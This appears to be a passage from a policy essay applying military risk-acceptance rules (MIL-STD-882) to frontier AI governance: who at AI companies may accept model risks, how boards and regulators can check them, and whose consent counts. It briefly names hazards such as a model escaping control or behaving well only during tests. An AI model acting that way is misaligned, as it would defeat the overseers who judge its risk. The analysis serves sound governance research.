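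| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, with outside experts where needed | Not stated | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Technical staff | Technical staff | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Board and internal audit | No |

### How the four developers decide

Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on the models the company has released and some that only its staff use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report after that decision. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so one of the two people making the decision also helped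 build the models.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report, however, if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Escalation therefore depends on how the executives justify the risk. They can accept a very large risk themselves if they judge it to be worth the benefits without comparing it to anyone else's. The policy does not define "major role", and it leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two people making the decision, and so can influence whether it has to go to the board.

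The Trust's main power is over directors. Under the share structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, while the co-founders hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trustees, joined in July by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, own no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026). Since April the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August report.

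OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, which includes accepting any "residual risk", a term the Pentagon has dropped. The same person decides for models at both of OpenAI's capability thresholds, High and Critical.

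OpenAI (2025) reported before the Paris AI summit that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the committee's concerns are resolved. The company's restructuring later that year strengthened the committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

Google DeepMind comes closest to the military vocabulary. Its process ends in a "risk acceptance determination", and it has two tiers of capability, for significant and severe harm. A model in the upper tier needs a safety case, while one in the lower tier needs only an assessment of the remaining risk. The required evidence increases with the risk, but the same unnamed "governance function" appears in both tiers. The framework's one-paragraph governance section promises that responsibilities are clearly defined but does not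 define them. The February 2025 version had named three internal councils as examples. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

At Microsoft, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The executive officers then approve or reject the recommendation. The framework does not allow deployment of a model still rated high or critical, so the decision does not go to anyone more senior.

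None of the four companies has published tiers of risk-acceptance authority like the Pentagon's. One reason is that the Defense Department runs hundreds of programs and its top officials could not read every hazard log, whereas a company that releases a few major models a year can send each one to its chief executive. The companies' frameworks lack the lower tiers in particular. They concentrate on major releases and do not specify which manager may approve a routine hacking exercise, although such exercises caused the intrusions of 2026.

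### Proposals to import tiers and escalation

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, proposes giving every risk an owner, a senior manager personally responsible for managing it. A chief risk officer would advise and challenge the owners but own no risks, because people who have to meet a release deadline are poor critics of the release. Risks that changed quickly would go to senior management under a set procedure. A board committee would oversee senior management's decisions, and internal auditors would report to the board rather than to the managers they audit. Outside auditors would add technical expertise.

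The framework includes a risk register that resembles a military hazard log. Each entry would list the owner, the risk before and after mitigation, the measurements that track it, and an action plan with deadlines. The owner is the person who manages the risk, whereas a military log also records who accepted it. Campos and colleagues also don't specify how senior someone must be to accept each level of risk. They use a limit called a risk tolerance, which regulators should ideally set. In one hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of a given economic loss below 1% a year. If the developer cannot provide that security, development stops, even if someone is willing to accept the risk.

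Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, had earlier adapted a model from banking in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams are the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists are the second, and internal auditors, who report to the board, are the third. The Air Force technical authority that approves risk ratings is roughly equivalent to the second line. Schuett's model makes it harder for a team to judge its own work, but like SaferAI's, it doesn't specify how much risk each manager may accept.

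Leonie Koessler and Schuett also reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries in 2023, and risk matrices were one of the two they discussed for evaluating risks. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), they and Markus Anderljung compared two possible triggers for decisions. Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, while risk thresholds limit how likely a given harm may be. For example, a risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use them to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

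That advice suggests a way to build tiers without relying on doubtful probabilities. A company could decide in advance that only the chief executive and the board may accept the risk from any model able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Staff could still argue about whether a model had that ability, which they can test, but they could not keep the decision at a lower rank by rating an attack Improbable.

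### The EU Code's rules

The European Union included part of this thinking in a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused.

For each systemic risk, a signatory must normally define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise it must reduce them first, which can mean restricting or recalling the model. The requirement to judge the risks together goes further than MIL-STD-882, under which officials accept one hazard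 at a time.

The code also divides responsibility among four roles:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone like the head of internal audit.

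OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the new laws, has sections on risk acceptance, risk tiers and the allocation of responsibility. But each signatory to the code sets its own tiers and defines acceptable risk for itself. The code does not require more senior approval when a model enters a higher tier, so a company could comply with the same decision-maker accepting risk at every tier.

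### A worked acceptance table

A developer that wanted to assign risk acceptance by rank would have to write its own rules. The following example is for a hypothetical company with a manager for each model, an executive in charge of all the models, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and a board safety committee of outside directors. The ranks are based on the Pentagon's, and the time limits are a matter of judgment.

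| Risk level | Who signs | On what evidence | Who must be told | Acceptance lasts at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model manager | Log entry with reasons for both ratings | Chief risk officer's staff | 12 months |
| Medium | Model manager, after the chief risk officer's staff approve the ratings | Tests of the exact configuration, including its tools and network access | Executive in charge of all models | 6 months |
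| Serious | Executive in charge of all models | The above, plus a separate team's attempts to defeat the safeguards, and any written dissent | Chief executive and board safety committee | 3 months |
| High | Chief executive and board safety committee, each with a veto | The above, plus a safety case and an outside review completed before the decision | Full board, the relevant regulator, and staff who work on the model | 3 months, or until the test or release ends |

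Any hazard that could plausibly cause extinction would count as High whatever its estimated probability, as would any function with Catastrophic potential whose required analysis is incomplete. Each acceptance would cover one configuration for one purpose. If a signer relied on the argument that competitors pose the same risk, the decision would go to someone one rank higher, as it can under Anthropic's policy.

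When an acceptance expired, exposure would have to stop until somebody signed again. This rule is stricter than the annual revalidation that the Navy's aviation command recommends, and a hospital that depends on a model could not easily cope if it suddenly lost access because a committee had failed to meet. The company would therefore need to start each renewal weeks early and have a safer configuration ready in case the signers refused.

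**Outside intrusion.** Suppose the company plans a series of hacking exercises. Since nobody can complete the code analysis for a neural network, the risk from an agent that could reach valuable systems defaults to High, and the chief executive and the board committee have to sign for it. They cannot sign for each run separately, because at one minute each, the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would take 2,350 hours, more than a working year. They would have to accept a whole series at once, with fixed limits on the network, the tools and the permitted targets.

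The table doesn't work if that description is wrong. In the 2026 incidents, the developer and its partner had misunderstood each other about internet access. Even if a chief executive had accepted the risk of running the agents on an isolated network, they would still have run on an open one. Such approval helps only if someone tests the connection immediately before the runs and has the power to cancel them. Two companies also controlled different parts of the test, which complicates the decision about who may accept the risk. In a joint defense program, the lead service has that authority, and the natural lead here is the company that supplies the model.

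A signed record would at least contain the answers to some of the questions asked after the incident. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen. Under the rules in the table, any written warning would be attached to the risk acceptance, along with the name of whoever overruled it.

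A model that substantially helps novices make bioweapons would also be rated High, so the signers would need an outside review. Secrecy makes this review difficult, because the reviewer has to see which dangerous tasks the model can perform, and few biosecurity experts have the clearance and are independent of the company. The signers must also decide whether they are accepting the total risk of an attack or only the risk their model adds, because if every company accepts only the risk it adds, nobody accepts the total.

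Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the rules in the table, an acceptance for the public model would not have covered contractors who used it without filters. That configuration would have needed its own acceptance and three renewals. But people request an acceptance only when they know the configuration has changed. If the filters went off by mistake, the company would need an automatic comparison between the configuration it had accepted and the one it was running to detect the change.

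**Loss of control** is a High risk by definition, and someone has to sign the risk acceptance early, because a system that could escape might do so while employees use it for research, months before any release. Google DeepMind requires a decision before internal deployments that it considers high-risk. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, though the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process before internal use.

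The table assigns the decision to the right people but includes no rule for making it, and weighing the evidence is the harder part. Anthropic's August report rates its claims in words, for example calling severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior "very unlikely". A chief executive can read the reasoning behind such a claim but has no failure rate to check it against. The company would also have to renew the acceptance every three months for as long as it trained advanced models. After ten renewals without a disaster, the eleventh would probably be a formality, much as the Osprey's known hazards became part of normal flying.

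### The seller signs for everyone else

In a defense program, a contractor builds the equipment and the government decides whether to accept the risk. Bell makes the Osprey's gearboxes, but no Bell executive can accept the risk of a crash on behalf of the Marine Corps. The government needs the aircraft to work and employs the people who fly in it.

An AI company builds the model, sells it and accepts the risk, while most of the people exposed are strangers who may never have used it. Its senior executives also have different incentives from their counterparts in defense acquisition. A component acquisition executive has a wider view than a program manager, is usually less attached to any one program, and has no share in its profits. A chief executive also has a wider view, but is often a major shareholder, answers to investors, and may be preparing to sell shares to the public. In such a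 company, sending a decision upward can move it closer to the person who would gain most from accepting the risk.

The contrast between defense officials and AI executives has limits. Defense officials also have schedules to meet and careers to protect, and the Air Force weighed the risk from the F-35's ejection seat against its need for pilots. An AI company's chief executive has good reasons to avoid a disaster, which could ruin the company and kill the executive's own family. Some people who run AI companies have warned about extinction more loudly than most politicians have.

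But a company's incentive to avoid harm stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company can lose. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and a new model would earn it $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $5 billion, and the release looks profitable. The expected damage to everyone is $50 billion, five times the profit. The person with the highest authority to accept risk could approve this release without being reckless or dishonest, because they would be weighing the profit against the owners' loss instead of the total damage.

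### Checks on the chief executive

The obvious remedy is to give the decision to outside directors or trustees who own no shares. They can in principle weigh the $50 billion, but they depend on the executives for information and can find it hard to enforce a refusal. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The dispute was not about accepting a particular risk, but directors will remember its outcome when they consider vetoing a release.

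Anthropic's Trust has a similar weakness. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. An earlier version, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), had a comparable override that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe against them. Investors have a case for such a clause, since trustees can also make mistakes and nobody else could remove them, but it makes the veto weakest when the most money depends on it.

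Well-intentioned leaders may also be replaced. Fried, quoted in Fortune (2026), accepts that OpenAI's current leaders are unlikely to do anything extreme soon, but thinks the structure has to work for decades, under less congenial successors. His example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board ended up in conflict with the company's owner. He puts little weight on OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, retains veto rights and state attorneys general still require it to focus on safety.

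Independent review gives the directors information they lack. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to measure the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily replace junior researchers. The conclusion may have been correct, but a director who knew how it was reached would have had reason to ask for more evidence.

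Anthropic's reviewer criteria are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the organization should not depend entirely on business from Anthropic and similar companies. However, the policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their findings can arrive after the chief executive has decided. The findings can embarrass the company, but the reviewers have no power to stop it. The worked table therefore puts the review before the signature.

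Liability changes a company's calculation of which risks to accept by making it pay for the harm it causes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear power, where an operator that neglects security remains liable for what intruders do. Under the same principle, a developer with weak filters would be liable for a terrorist's bioweapon attack. The paper also points out that following industry practice is no defense in American law. In 1932, most tugboats had no working radio receiver, but a court still found one tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

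In the $5 trillion example, though, victims cannot recover more than the company has. American law addresses the same problem in nuclear power by capping what operators owe, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap does not limit the damage from an accident. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore most useful for hazards like outside intrusion, where the victims survive and the company can afford to pay.

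Formal risk acceptance might also discourage honest records. A log showing that a chief executive knowingly accepted a High risk would help a plaintiff's lawyer, so company lawyers may advise executives to write less down. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation instead lowers a careful company's legal exposure, because the company can show that it acted reasonably. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether courts treat a missing record as evidence of negligence. Lawmakers could settle that question by making the log compulsory.

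The remaining option is to add a tier above the company, which would restore the separation between builder and buyer. Some companies have asked for something like it. Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies should ideally judge developers' safety arguments, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a federal framework because voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough. Bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. The EU's AI Act already empowers the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

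Governments have interests of their own. An official who fears falling behind a rival country may accept a risk that a cautious company would refuse, and a ministry that wants to use the model itself has a stake in approving it. Still, a public official does not make a fortune from a release and acts for at least some of the people exposed to it. High risks should probably require signatures from both the company and the government, because the company knows the model better and either party could then block a release.

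### Risks that nobody may accept

In every tier so far, some official can accept the risk. MIL-STD-882 sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted, so a developer that copied it would let its chief executive accept a 10% chance of human extinction, provided the required paperwork was complete. Most people would consider that absurd. No employee, director or president can plausibly claim the right to take that risk with everyone's life.

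Aviation has a risk limit that no airline executive can waive. Campos and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's rule that catastrophic failures must be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Regulators can enforce it because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft parts fail. Engineers know very little about how people might lose control of an AI system. Suppose a regulator set the maximum at one in a million per year. The median expert forecast, assuming rapid progress, is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which works out to about 2,000 times that limit. The forecast covers the whole industry and includes deliberate attacks, so it does not apply to any one company, but no developer could prove that its own share was small enough. The regulator would have to either stop every developer or accept invented numbers.

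A limit based on conditions would be easier to check. The rules could forbid anyone to accept the risk of a hacking exercise if the network was not tested that day, or of an autonomous agent if its developer has no tested way to shut it down. They could also forbid the release of a model that fails a fixed test. xAI's August 2025 framework took this approach to some misuse, requiring the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. An inspector can verify such a condition without estimating the probability of catastrophe. But a model can meet every condition and still be dangerous, for example if it behaves well only during tests. Conditions are therefore useful as minimum requirements, but somebody must still judge the risk of a model that meets them.

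A company that sets its own limit can also remove it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, so in effect the people whom the limit restrained could ask to have it lifted. The board must approve any change and consult the Trust, but it does not need the Trust's agreement.

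Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company kept two narrower promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their precautions. It also says it may pause in other circumstances. But both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and in a close race with secretive rivals neither may ever apply. Every other developer can also make Anthropic's argument for continuing, so all of them take a risk that each might have refused alone. Preventing this requires a limit that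 binds all developers at once, which no company can impose.

A company could begin enforcing its rules on risk acceptance by controlling access to its models. Anthropic (2026) lists multi-party authorization for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, among its planned security measures in 2024, so that no employee can reach them alone. A developer could apply the same idea to risk acceptance by setting its servers to block a new model until the chief risk officer and the board committee have both approved its configuration. A chief executive could order engineers to remove the lock, but several people would have to cooperate, and any of them could object. Anthropic already lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and it sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member as well. It also promises to show each unredacted Risk Report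 to at least 200 employees, which makes a breach harder to hide.

A penalty imposed from outside the company has to be large enough to matter and come early enough to help. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. A company with $100 billion in revenue would risk a $3 billion fine, and might reasonably decide to pay it for the $10 billion profit in the earlier example. The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat, but it works only while the model is on servers the company controls. A regulator cannot retrieve weights released for anyone to download, or a system that has already escaped. For those hazards, an inspector would need to check the conditions before the company trains the model or gives it to its own researchers, when there may not yet be a product to recall or customers to complain.

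## Obtaining agreement from those exposed to the risk

The official who accepts a risk is rarely the person it would hurt. MIL-STD-882 therefore requires the user representative to agree before an official accepts a Serious or High risk.

### Who the user representative is

Under the Department of Defense's definition, who serves as the representative depends on the event. When a program puts equipment into operational use, the representative is the command or agency with a formal mandate to speak for the users when the Pentagon sets requirements and buys equipment. For any other event, such as a test, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. If a test unit tries out the diesel generator, that unit's command must agree, even if a different command will use the generators later.

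The representative must be a peer of the official who accepts the risk. A captain who flies the aircraft would find it hard to refuse an assistant secretary. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015) gives examples such as a general paired with another general or with a senior civilian executive. The representative takes part throughout the system's life and must formally concur before the official accepts any Serious or High risk, but not before the official accepts a Medium one.

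According to Forbes, the purpose of requiring agreement is to let operators and maintainers block a risk they find unacceptable, because they will be exposed to it and the acquisition officials will not. However, operational commanders can accept operational risks without consulting acquisition officials. If the user representative refuses a High risk on an aircraft already in service, each operating commander decides whether to ground their own part of the fleet or accept the risk and keep flying.

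Silence can also count as agreement. Under a 2015 Air Force policy, a program manager who found a High risk that nobody had accepted had to notify the acquisition executive and the lead command within 24 hours. Unless one of them objected, the notice created an interim acceptance, typically for several days. The Air Force allowed this because the Pentagon's rule would otherwise have grounded a whole fleet as soon as an engineer revised a rating.

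### How far concurrence amounts to consent

Concurrence differs from a patient's consent to surgery, where the patient knows the risks, can refuse, and decides only for themselves. The general who concurs decides for others and will probably never ride in the aircraft. Service members volunteered for a dangerous job, but they cannot resign when a new hazard appears, and refusing a lawful order to fly is a crime. They also may not know about the risk, just as Osprey crews did not know about the gearbox assessments.

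The representative also belongs to the same organization as the official who wants to accept the risk. In the Air Force, both ultimately answer to the same service secretary, who may want the aircraft delivered on time. The representative can still refuse, as the Air Force did when it barred light pilots from the F-35.

Concurrence is therefore more like a guardian's decision than individual consent. Its main strength is that the representative has a stake in both outcomes, because the command loses people if it agrees too easily and goes without equipment it needs if it refuses too often.

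Under MIL-STD-882, programs must consider harm to the public when they identify hazards, but no one represents the public when an official accepts the risk. If a missile test could drop debris on a nearby farm, the official needs agreement from the test unit's command but not from the farmer.

The 2023 amendment on civilian harm left this arrangement in place, and Hales lists no change to the user representative. Hales reports that the amendment added reducing civilian harm to the commitments in the foreword and encouraged specialists in civilian harm to use the standard. Its new definition of civilian harm mainly covers casualties and damage from military operations during hostilities, which would not include a peacetime test. Most people exposed to a frontier AI model are in the farmer's position.

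### Whether anyone may impose a risk without consent

Requiring everyone's consent is not a workable alternative. If one person in a million objected to a risk that affected all of humanity, 8,000 people could each veto it. Everyday life also depends on risks that nobody agreed to, such as the small danger that drivers pose to pedestrians. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it is permissible. A limit of zero would forbid driving, but if any chance short of certainty were permissible, the right would protect very little.

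Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. It allows that right to be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because pedestrians also use ambulances and buy food that arrives by truck. It is harder for AI to pass, because a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco. A developer could reply that AI will bring the farmer better medicine, but Hansson's test would require an arrangement under which the farmer actually benefits.

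**Hypothetical consent** is what people would agree to if someone explained the choice to them. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends a related approach, on which a vaccine that improves every child's prospects can be justified to each child beforehand, even if it will kill a few of them. The same reasoning could favor a dangerous AI system. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each living person one extra year of life. Someone with 20 years left would gain on average, since 98% of 21 years is about 20.6. A baby with 80 years left would lose, since 98% of 81 is about 79.4. So even perfectly informed and selfish people would disagree. Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical consent on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Letting a developer decide what strangers would have said is also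 risky.

**Majority consent** at least involves real people. Democracies approve power stations and speed limits over the objections of a minority, who can then campaign to reverse the decision. No campaign could reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority for such risks. However, a high threshold also lets a minority deny everyone else the benefits.

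**Compensation**, like liability, suits outside intrusion better than extinction, because compensation for extinction would have to be paid in advance. If a developer divided the entire $10 billion profit from the release in the earlier example among everyone alive, each person would get $1.25. Payment can also reduce support. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the question included yearly compensation. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had weakened people's sense of civic duty.

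People not yet born cannot agree, vote or take payment. Parfit's non-identity problem adds a further difficulty. Large decisions change which people meet and have children, so someone born in 2150 into a world that AI had damaged might never have existed if today's developers had been more careful. It is therefore hard to say that the developers made that person worse off. After extinction, no such person would exist. If Narveson is right that morality is indifferent to creating happy people, nobody needs to represent those who would never be born. Those who disagree could appoint a representative. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot block their decisions. A commissioner with a veto would be hard to hold to account, because the people represented could never complain.

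### Who could speak for the people exposed to AI

Under the standard's definition, a stand-in must speak for the people exposed to the risk, hold the same rank as the official accepting it, and be able to refuse. For a High risk at an AI company, the stand-in must therefore be a peer of the chief executive. The three hazard columns in the following table show whom each candidate would speak for.

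| Candidate | Outside intrusion | Bioweapon | Loss of control | Equal rank? | Able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Few of the victims | Themselves, and possibly the attacker | Themselves | Only the largest | Can stop buying, but cannot stop a release |
| Employees | Hardly any of the victims | Themselves | Themselves | No | Can protest or resign |
| Public panel | Some domestic victims | The public it is drawn from | The public it is drawn from | Only if a law grants it | Only if a law grants it |
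| Regulator | Domestic victims | Its own country's public | Its own country's public | Yes, with a strong mandate | Yes, if the law allows it |
| Legislature | Domestic victims | Its own country's public | Its own country's public | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Other governments | Foreign victims | Their own publics | Their own publics | Yes | Mostly within their own borders |

Individual consent is partly possible for outside intrusion. Professional security testers get the owner's written permission before they attack a system, and an AI developer can do the same for every intended target. The hazard is that the agent attacks someone else, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. A cybersecurity regulator can best represent those victims, because it can examine a test's network settings quickly and keep them secret. A legislature could not review individual tests, and a panel of ordinary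 citizens would need a lot of technical help.

Customers are a particularly bad choice to represent the people exposed to the bioweapon hazard, because the attacker may be one of them. A public panel could discuss how much risk is worth taking for better medicine, but it could not safely see the test results. A regulator whose staff have security clearances could review those results. However, an engineered virus would cross borders, and a national regulator might give foreign deaths too little weight.

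No existing body represents everyone exposed to loss of control. The US Congress represents about 4% of the world's people. Other governments represent most of the rest, but banning a model from their own markets would not protect their people if it escaped from an American data center. A treaty could give these governments a vote on the most dangerous systems. Requiring a large majority would be more workable than giving every country a veto, which any of them could use to block a rival's project for strategic reasons.

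Employees know the most about these systems, though many own shares in the company and all of them rank below the chief executive. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

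### The argument for democratic risk limits

A representative who can refuse a risk still needs some idea of how much is too much. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable because no public body has done so. The paper starts from the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much of it to tolerate. He thought that a society that hands that decision to its experts is becoming autocratic.

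Khlaaf and Myers West therefore want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and courts to set risk limits for AI, including how many deaths society will accept. Engineers would then have to show that a system meets those limits. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that setting the limits can take years or decades, which is a serious drawback when new models come out every few weeks.

MIL-STD-882 fits their argument less well than they imply. They describe the standard as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but it sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted. An appointed executive and a military command decide, without public deliberation.

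A limit for AI would have to cover both individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, and societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. Starr, who distinguished the two, suggested an upper bound on individual risk from nuclear power of one in 10,000 a year. Applied to all eight billion people, that bound alone would permit 800,000 deaths a year or a one in 10,000 annual chance of extinction.

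Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risks from AI as speculative and think companies use them to justify a race with China. Their case for democratic limits does not depend on that view. A public body might well hear the evidence and decide that extinction is its main concern.

### Experiments in asking the public

AI companies have asked the public for input, though on other questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the results. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed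 less social bias.

Meta and Stanford University held a larger forum the same year, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After reading briefing materials and talking to experts, most participants were willing to let chatbots behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to AI.

These projects show that ordinary people can produce usable rules for AI. But the participants discussed how a chatbot should behave, and nobody asked them what chance of catastrophe they would accept. They also had no power to stop a release, so they would not meet the standard's requirements for rank and the power to refuse.

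Opinion polls reach more people than panels do but require less thought from each person. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one poll found American voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. A panel that had to weigh slower medical research against a lower risk of disaster might give a different answer. A regulator could ask such a panel to recommend a limit, then either adopt it or explain publicly why not.

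### The federal bills of late 2026

Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government a power similar to the user representative's. The state frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do much less. They inform the public but don't require its agreement. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

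Hashim and colleagues compare the three main federal bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico obtained and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
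| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay | Block a model only for certain imminent risks of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

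The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, comes closest to military concurrence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow or undecided regulator would delay the release. Under the other proposals, the developer can release the model unless the government acts in time. This difference matters most for unprecedented hazards, because whichever side has to prove its case about them will usually lose.

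To stop a release under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to show that the danger is foreseeable and imminent, and that it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A military user representative can refuse a Serious risk to one soldier without proving that anything is imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended its policies as sensible but, after the criticism, said it would revise the bill.

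The SAFE AI Act has the widest reach. It would require tests before a company deploys a model, even internally, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could adopt stronger protections. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

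Other proposals would give the power to different departments. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the most powerful models to go through an Energy Department testing program before they reach the market. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would let the public withdraw its agreement, but would not give it a way to agree beforehand.

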